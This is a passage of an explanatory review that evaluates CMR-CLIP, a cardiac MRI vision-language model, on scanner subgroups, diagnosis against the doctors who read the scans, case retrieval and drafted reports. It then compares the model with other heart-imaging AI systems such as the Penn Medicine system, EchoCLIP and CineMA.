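CMR-CLIP's AUC of 0.819 for an abnormal right ventricle is hard to reconcile with its result in Guo and colleagues' ACDC test, where it did worse than chance at judging that ventricle's size. Although the two tests involved different tasks and scoring methods, the contrast is a reason not to rely heavily on results from 40 patients.

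### Magnet strength and scanner brand

In Cleveland, AUC hardly varied with the strength of the scanner's magnet. It averaged 0.767 for the 1,844 studies at 1.5 tesla and 0.762 for the 914 at 3 tesla (both averages calculated).

The cutoff problem appeared even within one hospital. CMR-CLIP ranked patients for weak pumping by the right ventricle slightly better at 3 tesla than at 1.5 tesla, with AUCs of 0.751 and 0.732. But its accuracy was 59.0% at 3 tesla, compared with 73.5% at 1.5 tesla. A hospital with both kinds of scanner might therefore need a separate cutoff for each.

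Other subgroups are too small to be informative. Only seven Florida patients had scans at 3 tesla, and the AUCs for that group range from 0 to 1. The 32 Siemens scans from Cleveland had an average AUC of 0.758, close to the 0.764 for Philips, but the score for an enlarged right ventricle appears to depend on two patients with the finding.

Both outside tests used Siemens scanners, so they provide little evidence of how well CMR-CLIP works on machines from GE, Canon or United Imaging. Tavakoli, Rahsepar and Kim (2025), in *Bridging the gap in cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging artificial intelligence implementations*, criticized an earlier heart MRI model because its developers trained and tested it only on Siemens scans. CMR-CLIP has passed a harder test, at least in how it ranks patients, by moving from Philips to Siemens scans.

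### Shifted and missing frames

The team's test with altered frames is also relevant to other hospitals, and CMR-CLIP handled it best. Shifting or swapping frames changed the embeddings less than hiding or removing frames. For the publicly available general models, altering a patient's exam could change the embedding more than substituting another patient's exam. VideoMAE-CLIP's sensitivity to such changes may help explain why its performance dropped more in Florida.

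However, the test measured changes in embeddings, not in diagnoses, and a small change could still move a patient across a cutoff. Losing a few frames is also less serious than losing an entire series, such as the LGE images. CMR-CLIP's performance on the shorter exams that the team excluded is largely unknown.

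## Does it diagnose as well as the doctors who read the scans?

Only one test compares CMR-CLIP with doctors. The model put 213 of 246 patients in the right diagnostic group, while the doctors' original reports were right about 202. But the doctors did slightly better than the model among patients whose reports gave a diagnosis.

The paper's first draft did not compare CMR-CLIP with the doctors who read the scans. After a referee asked for that comparison, Nakashima and colleagues added one using the 807 patients from the hospital's earlier amyloidosis model. These patients' doctors had suspected infiltrative disease or hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The team had each patient's final diagnosis and the diagnosis in the original MRI report. For the test patients, the team had also graded by hand how confident the report was. The task was to distinguish between amyloidosis, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy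 and other conditions.

Because the final diagnosis could draw on later tests such as biopsies, the model could be right where the doctor who read the scan was wrong. By contrast, *Development of an automated, reliable, and clinically meaningful artificial intelligence (AI) tool* excluded uncertain diagnoses and used test labels that a cardiologist had checked and corrected, so a model tested this way can at best agree with the cardiologist.

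### The score

Nakashima and colleagues published the number of patients CMR-CLIP got right at each level of reader confidence. These totals are calculated from those counts:

| Final diagnosis | Patients | CMR-CLIP right | Readers right, any mention | Readers right, moderate or high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloidosis | 97 | **80** (82.5%) | 75 (77.3%) | 61 (62.9%) |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 85 | 77 (90.6%) | **82** (96.5%) | 76 (89.4%) |
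| Other conditions | 64 | **56** (87.5%) | 45 (70.3%) | 34 (53.1%) |
| All | 246 | **213** (86.6%) | 202 (82.1%) | 171 (69.5%) |

The doctors' score depends heavily on which reports count as correct. The report for the man who gets short of breath on the stairs said that diffuse bright areas raised suspicion of amyloidosis. If a nuclear scan later confirmed the disease, that report would count as correct under "any mention" but might not under the stricter count. "Any mention" seems fairer, because a cautious report is still useful if it leads to the right follow-up test.

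Under the stricter count, reports named amyloidosis with moderate or high confidence for 62.9% of the 97 patients who had it. The team misleadingly told the referees that readers "correctly diagnosed amyloidosis in 62.9% of cases when they were strongly confident", which sounds as if confident doctors were wrong more than a third of the time. The counts don't show how often that happened.

Chance could also explain the model's overall lead. CMR-CLIP was right about 28 patients whose reports had the wrong diagnosis or none, and wrong about 17 whose reports were right. If the model and the doctors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven.

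### Was it a fair contest?

CMR-CLIP had an easier task than the doctors. It chose among three answers after training on other patients from the same group of 807, while the doctors wrote free text during routine care and could name any disease or none.

This difference matters most for the "other conditions", where the model has its biggest lead. The doctors did not give the correct diagnosis for 19 of those 64 patients, and in 18 of those cases the report gave no diagnosis at all. CMR-CLIP had to give an answer, and "other" was the correct one for all of these patients, even though it doesn't identify their condition.

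Across all three groups, 22 reports gave no diagnosis. Excluding those patients, the doctors correctly diagnosed 202 of 224 (90%) and CMR-CLIP correctly diagnosed 197 (88%). The missing diagnoses could reasonably be counted as failures, since they give little guidance to the physician who ordered the scan. But the images are sometimes inconclusive, and a doctor is then right to wait for another test.

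The doctors had advantages too. They could look at the whole exam, including images that CMR-CLIP doesn't use, and they normally knew why a colleague had ordered it. Doctors also diagnose hypertrophic cardiomyopathy partly from the MRI scan, so the original report may have influenced the final diagnosis. That could be one reason they got 82 of those 85 patients right.

The number of patients is also inconsistent. The published counts add up to 246, but the team gives the size of the test set as 264 in the text. Two digits were probably swapped, because the team set aside 30% of the 807 patients for testing, or about 242, and the percentages in the text match the published counts.

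The team described the split as random, yet 39% of the test patients had amyloidosis, compared with 31% of the full group. A random split would rarely produce such a large difference. The difference has little effect on the result, though. With the full group's mix of diseases, the model would score 87% and the doctors 82%.

A more important limitation is that all of these patients came from Ohio. The earlier amyloidosis model also beat the doctors there, but not at Cleveland Clinic Florida, where human readers were 15% more accurate, according to Cleveland Clinic. Kwon says this is because the Florida patients more often had advanced disease, which is easier to recognize. CMR-CLIP's small lead could also disappear at a hospital with more obvious cases.

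### How much do doctors disagree?

A different group of doctors might have scored differently on the same scans, because readers don't always agree, especially about scarring. In *The extent of late gadolinium enhancement can be assessed fast and reproducible* (2013), two observers examined 88 people who had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or carried a mutation that causes it. The observers disagreed about whether 10 of these people had any enhancement. In 8 of those 10, the observer who saw enhancement thought it covered less than 5% of the heart muscle.

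Readers at less specialized hospitals can do about as well. In *Accuracy of stress perfusion cardiac magnetic resonance imaging in a district hospital* (2023), two local readers and a reference reader each classified the LGE images of 113 patients as negative, borderline or abnormal. One local reader agreed with the reference reader on 101 patients and the other on 106.

Doctors can disagree more when a diagnosis depends on several subtle signs. In *Inter-center variability in the application of the Lake Louise Criteria* (2016), experienced readers at two centers examined the same 20 patients with suspected myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. One center found enhancement in 18 patients and the other in 15. For swelling of the muscle, another sign of the disease, the numbers were 17 and 12.

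Measuring the amount of scar can be even harder. *Quantification of myocardial scar of different etiology* (2024) reports how well readers agreed when they measured it by hand, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. On standard LGE images, agreement was 0.73 for ischemic heart disease, 0.40 for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and −0.75 for non-ischemic cardiomyopathy. A negative value means two readers' measurements of the same patient differed more than measurements of different patients typically did. This can happen when all the patients have similar amounts of scar.

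But readers don't always disagree this much about non-ischemic disease. In *Dark-Blood Late Gadolinium Enhancement MRI Is Noninferior to Bright-Blood LGE* (2023), they agreed almost perfectly on whether patients with non-ischemic disease had enhancement, and their agreement on the amount of scar was 0.94 on standard images. How much doctors disagree depends on the patients, the readers and the method of measurement.

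Disagreement among experts about the images is unlikely to fully explain CMR-CLIP's weak result for enhancement, although the developers partly attributed the result to expert disagreement. Readers in the 2013 and 2023 studies agreed on whether enhancement was present in roughly nine patients out of ten or more, while CMR-CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 63.6%. Inconsistencies in the reports, which supplied the test labels, may explain more of the gap.

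### Other contests between AI and heart MRI readers

AI has beaten doctors at recognizing amyloidosis before, under conditions that favored the AI. *Deep Learning Supplants Visual Analysis by Experienced Operators* (2021) tested a neural network and three experienced readers on distinguishing amyloidosis from other causes of a thick heart wall, using cine images alone. The network classified 82.5% of patients correctly, compared with 66.0% for the readers. But doctors rely heavily on LGE images to recognize this disease, and the readers didn't have them. The Cleveland doctors had a full exam, which may be why CMR-CLIP's lead over them was much smaller.

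A harder problem is telling apart AL and ATTR amyloidosis, which arise from different misfolded proteins. Germain, Vardazaryan and colleagues (2023) tested this on 120 patients in *Deep Learning to Classify AL versus ATTR Cardiac Amyloidosis MR Images*. A network using cine images was 75.0% accurate, compared with 61.1% for one using LGE images and between 61.7% and 67.5% for the human readers. Always answering "AL" would have been right 58.3% of the time, so the LGE network and the least accurate reader got little from the images.

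*Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a 2026 review, describes a larger system that used data from 9,719 people at eight centers to diagnose 11 cardiovascular diseases. The system performed about as well as experienced cardiologists overall, and better on pulmonary arterial hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). This is much broader evidence than CMR-CLIP has from its 246 patients and three diagnostic groups.

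A team led by Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, published another system in March 2026. The team trained it on more than 300,000 MRI clips from about 20,000 patients, and it uses only images taken without a contrast agent. DAIC's *Study Shows AI Model Can Accurately Read Cardiac MRI Scans* (2026) has "AI matches specialists" under its headline, but the article describes the performance only as "approaching expert clinicians".

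### Would a doctor do better with the model's help?

In the Cleveland test, no doctor saw CMR-CLIP's answers before writing a report. The results can still show where its help might have been useful. These counts are added up across the three diagnostic groups:

| What the doctor's report contained | Patients | CMR-CLIP right |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, high confidence | 142 | 136 (96%) |
| Right diagnosis, moderate confidence | 29 | 24 (83%) |
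| Right diagnosis, low confidence | 31 | 25 (81%) |
| No diagnosis | 22 | 16 (73%) |
| Wrong diagnosis | 22 | 12 (55%) |

CMR-CLIP tended to have trouble with the same patients as the doctors. The doctors made 22 wrong diagnoses, 20 of them in patients with amyloidosis, but CMR-CLIP detected the disease in 10 of those 20. Those 10 patients might have got the right treatment sooner if the model's answer had prompted another test.

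A second doctor could review every case in which CMR-CLIP's diagnosis differs from the report's. This would have sent 17 correct diagnoses and at least 12 wrong ones for review, so at least two in five reviews would have involved a mistake in the report. The other 10 mistakes could have gone unnoticed, because the model was wrong about those patients too.

Kwon recommended a different approach for the earlier amyloidosis model, telling Cleveland Clinic that doctors should consult it only when they are unsure. Otherwise, she said, it could have changed a confident, correct diagnosis to a wrong one for 8% to 15% of patients. The equivalent figure for CMR-CLIP in Ohio is about 6%, or 11 of the 171 patients whose doctors were right with moderate or high confidence.

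The published counts allow a rough estimate of how Kwon's rule would work with CMR-CLIP if unsure doctors always accepted its answer. Doctors would keep their 171 confident, correct diagnoses. The model was right about 41 of the 53 patients whose reports gave either a hesitant correct diagnosis or no diagnosis, so the total would be 212 correct diagnoses.

The rest depends on how confident the doctors were when they were wrong, which the counts don't show. The total would stay at 212 if they were sure of all 22 wrong diagnoses, because they would never have consulted the model, and would rise to 224 if they were unsure of all of them. Alone, the doctors were right about 202 patients and the model about 213, so the rule would beat the model only if the doctors were unsure about some of the patients they got wrong.

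Confidence isn't always a good guide to expertise. In *Influence of Reader Expertise on Myocardial Infarction Detection* (2025), readers at three levels of training looked for scars from heart attacks, and those at the middle level were more confident than both the beginners and the most highly trained. A rule that relies on doctors to know when they need help may therefore work better for some doctors than for others.

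CMR-CLIP also did no better than the earlier model on the most difficult amyloidosis cases. Doctors had correctly named the disease with moderate or high confidence in 61 patients. CMR-CLIP got 58 of them right, three more than CRTonline reported for the earlier model in what appear to be the same patients. Of the other 36 patients, each model got 22 right.

Good AI advice helps only if doctors follow it. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) tested AI guidance for heart ultrasound rather than MRI. Five cardiologists looked for severe narrowing of the aortic valve with and without the guidance. Their average AUC was 0.865 without it and 0.883 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance, though two of the five improved significantly. None consistently accepted the AI's recommendations, but those who accepted them more often generally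 improved more.

Less experienced doctors may gain more from CMR-CLIP. In a study of brain MRI published in Radiology in May 2026, a large language model improved novices' accuracy the most and expert neuroradiologists' only slightly, according to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*. If the same is true of heart scans, the comparison with Cleveland Clinic's readers could understate how useful CMR-CLIP would be at a hospital without specialists. But doctors there might also find its mistakes harder to notice.

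Kwon has planned a more direct test of the earlier amyloidosis model. She intends to have expert colleagues review the test patients again and measure how the model's answers change their confidence in their original diagnoses.

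## Can it find similar cases and draft reports?

A doctor who is unsure about a scan may want to see earlier patients whose hearts looked the same. CMR-CLIP can search for them using either a scan or a text as the query. It turns the query into an embedding, ranks the stored items by their similarity to it, and returns the nearest. For the man who gets short of breath on the stairs, the nearest scans should belong to other patients with thick heart walls and diffuse bright areas.

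The published retrieval tests covered a narrower task. Nakashima and colleagues gave the model a report and had it rank all 2,758 held-out scans, only one of which belonged to that report. Recall at 10 is the share of reports whose own scan ranked in the top ten. The table also gives recall at 50, results for the 428 Florida studies, and calculated chance levels.

| Model | Cleveland, top 10 | Cleveland, top 50 | Florida, top 10 | Florida, top 50 |
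|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.36% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 10.5% |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.5% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| VideoMAE-CLIP | 19.1% | 49.1% | 9.6% | 37.9% |
| CMR-CLIP | **30.9%** | **63.4%** | **23.4%** | **56.1%** |

In Cleveland, CMR-CLIP put the right scan in the top ten for 30.9% of reports, about 85 times the chance level. When it searched for reports from scans, the figure was 30.2%. The two general-purpose models did hardly better than a random ranking. VideoMAE-CLIP had equaled CMR-CLIP in zero-shot classification there but did far worse at this task.

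The word "external" in the caption above the Cleveland results must be a mistake. OpenAI CLIP's 1.9% for the top 50 is about what guessing would give among Cleveland's 2,758 scans, whereas guessing among Florida's 428 would give 11.7%.

### A larger drop in Florida than it seems

CMR-CLIP's performance dropped more in Florida than the fall from 30.9% to 23.4% suggests, because the Florida set was smaller and so much easier to search. Ten scans are 2.3% of the Florida set, and the same share of the Cleveland set would be 64 scans. In Cleveland, the right scan was in the top 50 results for 63.4% of reports, compared with 23.4% for the top ten in Florida. The top-ten success rate was 85 times chance in Cleveland and 10 times chance in Florida.

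Differences in the reports may explain part of this. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* (Fang, Nakashima and colleagues, 2025) describes 428 Florida reports that appear to come from the same patients. At the main campus, a doctor in advanced training drafts each report and a senior doctor edits it. In Florida, senior doctors dictate reports directly, and their impressions are about a third shorter, which gives the model less to match. Half of the Florida reports also came from patients examined for possible infiltrative disease, and patients with similar problems are harder to tell apart.

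### What the search relies on

The team repeated the Cleveland test with fewer frames and with only one type of image:

| Images | Frames | Right scan in top 10 | Right scan in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cine and LGE | 1 | 12.4% | 30.1% |
| Cine and LGE | 4 | 22.9% | 48.0% |
| Cine and LGE | 8 | 25.6% | 51.0% |
| Cine and LGE | 16 | 29.2% | 54.8% |
| Cine and LGE | 32 | 29.6% | 56.2% |
| Cine and LGE | 64 | 30.9% | 63.4% |
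| Cine only | 36 | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| LGE only | 28 | 26.3% | 53.3% |

With a single frame, the model scored 12.4%, two fifths of its full score. One frame can't show movement, so the model must have used something visible in a still image, perhaps chamber size or wall thickness. Going from 16 frames to 64 added less than two points to the top-ten score, though it improved the top-50 score more.

Cine images alone and LGE images alone each reached at least 85% of the full top-ten score, so the two types evidently carry much of the same information about a patient. A large scar, for example, shows up as a bright area on LGE and often as a weakly moving wall on cine. Combining them still helps, and not only because it adds frames. The model scored about three points higher with 32 frames of both types than with 36 cine frames or 28 LGE frames.

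The angle of the images matters too. Qiu and colleagues ran similar tests on CMRformer, using eight frames each time. Short-axis cine images alone gave a recall at 10 of 15.0%, and adding the four-chamber view, a second angle on the moving heart, raised it to 21.1%. Then adding LGE images, a second type of image, raised it less, to 23.7%.

### Is the matching scan what a doctor needs?

Doctors rarely need to find the scan that belongs to a particular report, because hospital records already link the two. They are more likely to want a clinically similar case, but recall at 10 counts such a case as a failure if it belongs to another patient.

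Suppose 100 of the stored patients have unremarkable hearts and nearly identical reports. Even a model that understood every scan perfectly could only rank those 100 in random order, so the one counted as correct would be in the top ten 10% of the time. The other 90% of searches would count as failures, even though all ten results would be useful to the doctor. The published scores may therefore understate how useful the search is for common conditions.

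They could also overstate it. The Cleveland scans span about 15 years, during which scanners and protocols changed. If doctors' phrasing changed as well, a model could narrow the search by matching the look of an older scan with the wording of its period. That would raise its score without helping it find patients with similar hearts, and the published tests don't rule this out.

Still, recall seems to reflect something medically relevant. Qiu and colleagues found that versions of CMRformer better at retrieval also tended to be better at classifying diseases. A more direct test would count how many of the ten nearest scans come from patients with the same final diagnosis. The team had 1,939 studies with such diagnoses but has not published a test of this kind.

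### Two ways to draft a report

The first version of the research had no test of report writing. After a referee objected, Nakashima and colleagues added two methods.

One method is to reuse an existing report. CMR-CLIP compares the new scan with the stored training scans, finds the most similar one and copies the impression from its report. This is simple and uses sentences written by a doctor, but they describe a different patient. If the scan most similar to that of the man on the stairs belongs to a patient with a small scar as well as amyloidosis, the draft will include the scar even if he doesn't have one.

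The other method, CMR-TARGET, is a transformer that writes new text. It receives CMR-CLIP's embedding of the scan along with the indication, the doctor's written reason for ordering the exam. It then produces the impression one piece at a time, based on these inputs and the text it has already written.

The team compared both kinds of draft with the doctors' impressions for the 2,758 test studies, using two standard measures of how much texts overlap. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. BLEU-4 measures how many of the draft's single words and runs of two, three and four words also appear in the doctor's impression. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

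Neither measures whether a draft is medically correct. Suppose the doctor wrote "The left ventricle is thick and pumps normally". These are the scores for two possible drafts (calculated):

| Draft | Correct? | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The left ventricle is thick and pumps poorly" | No | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| "Wall thickness is increased with preserved systolic function" | Yes | 0.13 | 0 |

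The wrong draft scores far higher because it differs from the original by only one word. Over thousands of reports, higher scores suggest that drafts resemble what doctors write, but they don't measure how many contain a dangerous mistake.

The last row in the next table comes from the team's check for word-for-word copying:

| Text compared with the real impression | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
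| Impression copied from the nearest scan | 0.072 | 0.215 |
| CMR-TARGET's draft | 0.236 | 0.390 |
| Most similar training impression, found by its text | 0.308 | 0.463 |

Copying impressions from archived reports worked poorly. The archive contained impressions much closer to the real ones, but the search by scan usually didn't pick them. This is the nearest thing to a published test of finding similar cases, and the result isn't encouraging. However, the low scores could partly reflect doctors describing the same heart differently, and the team gave no score for a randomly chosen impression as a baseline.

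CMR-TARGET did much better, but it was also given the indication. If a doctor orders a scan to "evaluate for amyloidosis", a program could write a plausible impression about amyloidosis without using the images. The published scores don't include a generator that received only the indication, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the scan. The team nonetheless told the referees that the experiments confirmed the embeddings could be used to generate "coherent, clinically useful impressions".

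### Do the drafts get the findings right?

Another referee asked for an evaluation that went beyond word overlap, in which clinicians would check key facts in the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. The referee suggested checking the ejection fraction category, whether the left ventricle was thickened, and the pattern of enhancement.

The team used software instead. The language model that had extracted findings from doctors' impressions now did the same for CMR-TARGET's drafts, and the team counted how often the two agreed. The last column shows CMR-CLIP's zero-shot F1 scores for comparison:

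| Finding | Agreement with the doctor's report | F1 score | Zero-shot F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle pumps weakly | 89.2% | 0.799 | 0.593 |
| Right ventricle pumps weakly | 93.1% | 0.403 | 0.323 |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 89.6% | 0.763 | 0.555 |
| Enlarged right ventricle | 93.1% | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Thickened left ventricle | 89.6% | 0.668 | 0.600 |
| Enhancement on LGE images | 71.5% | 0.801 | 0.692 |
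| Widened aorta | 83.2% | 0.253 | 0.275 |

Average agreement with the doctors was 87.0%, the figure the team gave the referees. The drafts were fairly reliable about the left ventricle. For an enlarged right ventricle, agreement was 93.1%, but the F1 score was only 0.258. A program that never mentioned the condition would have agreed with the doctors about 92% to 95% of the time. Together, the drafts' agreement and F1 scores imply that they correctly reported the condition in about 33 patients and were wrong about 190 others. The zero-shot results imply that at least 139 test patients had it, so the drafts mentioned it in fewer than a quarter of them. The zero-shot test had the opposite problem, with far too many false alarms.

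Errors by the software that checked the drafts are unlikely to explain the low F1 score. The software appears to be the model that Fang and colleagues built, which had an F1 score of 0.98 for detecting mentions of an enlarged right ventricle in Cleveland reports. Its F1 score for enhancement was lower, at 0.72. The three medical students and one resident who labeled its test reports also had low agreement about enhancement (0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some of the drafts' apparent errors about enhancement may therefore be the software's mistakes.

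Fang and colleagues' model cannot replace a clinician in identifying the pattern of enhancement, which the referee specifically mentioned. Its F1 score on this task was below 0.1.

The check also omits much of what makes an impression useful, because none of the seven findings is a diagnosis or a recommendation. A draft for the man on the stairs could correctly describe a thick left ventricle with enhancement and get full marks without mentioning amyloidosis or the nuclear scan. If the team used Fang and colleagues' scoring rule, they also scored "possible" findings the same as definite ones, and mild findings the same as severe ones.

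Getting findings right doesn't guarantee a good report or diagnosis. *CardioLens* tested general and medical AI models on all three tasks. One medical model, QoQMed-7B, scored 58.8% on individual findings, 49.7% on written reports and 20.5% on diagnosis.

### How often do the drafts make things up?

A hallucination is a statement in AI-written text that has no basis in the data, such as a mention of a scar that isn't in the images. The referee asked whether CMR-TARGET's drafts contained any and how often. Nakashima and colleagues agreed that a rate would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work, because hallucinations are hard to define and doctors' reports aren't entirely accurate. They asked whether a draft would be wrong to mention both hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and infiltrative disease if the doctor's report mentioned the first but not the second.

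A draft that names two possible diseases may simply be more cautious than the doctor, but many cases are clearer, and the team already had the data to count some of them. For each finding, it could have reported how often the drafts mentioned it when the doctor's report did not. The published scores combine these additions with omissions, so anywhere from none to about 84 of the 190 errors about an enlarged right ventricle could be additions (calculated).

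*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* found hallucinations in 0.3% to 17.4% of reports, depending on which of five AI models wrote them. Reviewers also flagged one of 1,425 reports written by radiologists, but on closer inspection it was a matter of interpretation. Chest X-rays are simpler than heart MRI scans, and human reviewers still had to judge the drafts, but the study shows that hallucinations can be defined well enough to measure.

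### What clinicians thought of other systems' reports

In *BAAI Cardiac Agent* (2026), six radiologists with different levels of experience scored heart MRI reports that a different AI system wrote for 200 patients from the Beijing hospital. Each report could earn up to 70 points for medical accuracy, including the diagnosis, measurements and enhancement, and up to 30 for completeness and structure. The two most senior radiologists gave the agent an average of 86.5 out of 100, compared with 51.7 for Qwen-VL-30B, a general-purpose model, and 13.5 for LLaVA-Med, a medical one. The less experienced radiologists gave all the systems higher scores.

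Unlike the check on CMR-TARGET, this test covered diagnoses and measurements. But the scoring rules deducted at most 10 points for hallucinations, so a report with a serious invented finding could still score 90. The researchers claimed their system achieved "zero hallucination" but gave no count from the 200 reports. The radiologists used the doctors' reports as the reference and didn't score them, so the result doesn't show how close the agent came to a human-written report.

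*MRI2Rep* (2026), a study of liver MRI, made that comparison. Two radiologists looked at the images for 100 cases and judged the accompanying reports, 40 by AI and 60 by doctors, without knowing which were which. One radiologist accepted 75% of the AI reports and 95% of the doctors', and the other accepted 70% and 100%. Software that judged the AI reports accepted 61.8%.

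## How does it compare with other AI systems built for heart imaging?

AI systems for heart scans differ mainly in what they learn from. CMR-CLIP learns from doctors' reports. Others learn from images alone, from measurements and health records, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity, or from questions about anatomy. Some can measure the heart, which CMR-CLIP can't. It is hard to tell whether any of them reads scans better than CMR-CLIP, because almost every team has tested its system on different data.

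### Reports from three hospital groups instead of one

CMR-CLIP most closely resembles the Penn Medicine system, which also has a video encoder and a text encoder and learns by matching scans with reports. The research behind that system began at Stanford University. *A Generalizable Deep Learning System for Cardiac MRI* (Shad, Zakka and colleagues, 2023) first described the system, and the paper appeared in a journal in March 2026.

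It uses only cine films, not LGE images. It processes each film separately instead of joining them into one sequence, and is trained to match all the films from an exam to the same report. For a diagnosis, a small extra network weights each view. This works with any number of views, whereas CMR-CLIP's developers excluded every exam that lacked one of six required series.

The training text also differs. CMR-CLIP learns from the impression alone, while Shad and colleagues drew five random sentences from the whole report at each training step. Their model would therefore sometimes train on details mentioned only in the findings, such as a slightly enlarged right ventricle, and on details unrelated to disease. It learned to separate women from men, probably because some reports contained phrases such as "ADULT FEMALE".

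The scans came from Stanford, the University of California, San Francisco, and the hospital group MedStar, and were made on Siemens, GE and Philips machines. CMR-CLIP was trained on scans from one hospital group, almost all made on Philips machines.

The published totals make the training set look larger than it was, as with CMR-CLIP's "13,000 studies". Imaging Technology News (2026) wrote "Trained on 300,000+ scans", but these are individual film clips. The paper's figure of 19,041 scans matches the number of patients in all parts of the project, including 2,033 from Penn whose scans were used only for testing (calculated). The matching exercise used 9,427 scans, slightly fewer than CMR-CLIP's.

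The model needed labeled examples to recognize diseases. Shad and colleagues used a language model to extract labels for 39 conditions from reports. They then trained the heart-imaging model on 2,414 labeled scans and tested it on other patients. The AUC was 0.921 for amyloidosis and 0.910 for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. It was much lower for conditions that doctors usually identify with contrast or other kinds of images, at 0.744 for blood clots in the heart and 0.649 for certain tumors.

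CMR-CLIP's supervised AUCs for the first two diseases were higher, at 0.940 and 0.998, but its test included only patients with one of four heart muscle diseases. Shad and colleagues tested their model on patients with the usual mix of conditions at their hospitals, about 1% of whom had amyloidosis. Among 242 patients with non-ischemic cardiomyopathy, a group closer to CMR-CLIP's, its AUCs were 0.870 for amyloidosis and 0.925 for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The patients and labels still differ too much for a fair comparison.

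On the Penn scans, the system still performed well for amyloidosis and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy but much less well for holes between the ventricles and for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. One possible reason is that Penn's staff inject the contrast agent before recording the cine films, while the other three hospital groups inject it afterward. Injecting it first changes how bright the blood and muscle look in the films. CMR-CLIP could face the same problem at a hospital that also injects the agent first.

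The Penn system can also estimate the ejection fraction. The team kept most of the video encoder fixed and trained the rest on scans from UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. On other UK Biobank scans, the estimates were off by 3.3 percentage points on average. On a public set of American scans, the average error was 6.9 points, largely because the estimates were about 5.4 points too low. An underestimate of that size would lower the figure for the man on the stairs from 55% to 49.6%, just below the usual cutoff for a normal heart. Correcting for this reduced the average error to 4.9 points.

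Shad and colleagues also tested batch sizes of 16, 32 and 128. Larger batches gave better ejection fraction estimates, but the gain was too small to matter clinically. CMR-CLIP used a batch size of 16, and if the same holds for it, the small batches may have hurt its performance only slightly.

In the other experiment, the model searched more than 40,000 UK Biobank scans for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. It picked out 200 for doctors to check, and they found signs of the disease in 112 people not previously known to have it. The team expected to miss about 40% of cases at the cutoff it chose. CMR-CLIP's developers have published no screening test of this kind.

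### What a million ultrasound videos add

Heart ultrasound is far more common than heart MRI, so its archives are much larger. *Vision–language foundation model for echocardiogram interpretation* (Christensen, Vukadinovic and colleagues, 2024) describes EchoCLIP, a heart ultrasound model built at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Its dataset has 1,032,975 pairs of videos and text from 224,685 studies, compared with 13,786 studies in CMR-CLIP's dataset. EchoCLIP trained on about 18 times as many studies as CMR-CLIP (195,082 to 11,028). Several videos from one exam share the same text, so EchoCLIP's dataset has far fewer separate reports than pairs.

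EchoCLIP had so much data that it worked well with a simpler method, learning from single video frames. It could estimate the ejection fraction without any training for that task. Its average error was 7.1 percentage points on videos from Stanford, compared with 6.0 for an earlier specialized video model. Matching images with text can therefore teach a model to estimate numbers as well as identify categories, at least when there are enough reports.

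EchoCLIP-R, a version of the ultrasound model for longer texts, ranked the correct report in its top ten for 33.3% of images. CMR-CLIP did so for 30.2% of scans. EchoCLIP-R had a much harder task because it searched 21,484 reports, while CMR-CLIP searched 2,758.

EchoCLIP was trained on more data than CMR-CLIP but didn't score higher on every task. Its AUC was 0.82 for detecting a severely thickened left ventricle, while CMR-CLIP's was 0.849 for thickening of any degree, which should be harder to detect. MRI shows the heart muscle more clearly than ultrasound, which may partly make up for CMR-CLIP's smaller training set.

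### What images can teach without any text

A model can also learn from scans that have no written descriptions. CineMA, a model for cine films, trained on about 15 million images from 74,916 UK Biobank studies, according to Li and colleagues. Like VideoMAE-CLIP's video encoder, it learned by filling in hidden parts of the images.

To fill in a missing piece of the ventricle's wall, a network has to learn where the wall usually runs and how it moves. But this training doesn't teach it to connect a thick wall with the word "amyloidosis". A model trained only on images can't use a written description to find or sort scans, and it needs labeled examples for every new task.

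This kind of training suits measurement well. CineMA's average error for the ejection fraction was 3.34 points, about the same as the Penn system's. But Shad and colleagues pointed out that CineMA was trained entirely on UK Biobank scans and also tested on them, while their own model was first trained on American hospital scans. Tavakoli and colleagues noted that CineMA performed poorly on types of views that weren't in its training data.

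The CMR-CLIP paper also discusses a broader model by Jacob and colleagues, which learned from 36 million images of 27,524 people, including LGE images. Its accuracy in detecting disease was only about 70%, compared with 86–96% for models built for that task. It had only three frames from a single slice, so the result may reflect the missing images more than the training method. Data agreements prevent the developers from releasing the model.

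The same research supports the earlier finding that training on heart scans matters more than the model's design. Models trained on everyday photographs did poorly, sometimes worse than older networks. Training on heart MRI instead raised accuracy by as much as 70.7 percentage points on one task, recognizing views of the aorta.

Specialized models can do some jobs that CMR-CLIP can't, such as outlining scars. ScarNet, which Tavakoli's own team built to do this on LGE images, scored 0.912 for overlap with the correct outlines, where 1 is a perfect match.

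### Measurements, health records and heart tracings

ViTa, another model trained on UK Biobank data, matches each person's heart scan with a table of measurements and health information instead of text. Tables can be more precise about size, giving a ventricle's volume as 120 milliliters, for example, when a report may only describe it as "normal".

A model trained on tables can learn fine differences that a doctor wouldn't bother to describe, and every participant has the same columns. But it can't learn about a finding that has no column, such as an unusual pattern of enhancement. UK Biobank participants are also relatively healthy, so examples of rare heart muscle diseases are scarce. If older people in the health records have more heart disease, a model may also learn to recognize age and use it as a substitute for signs of disease.

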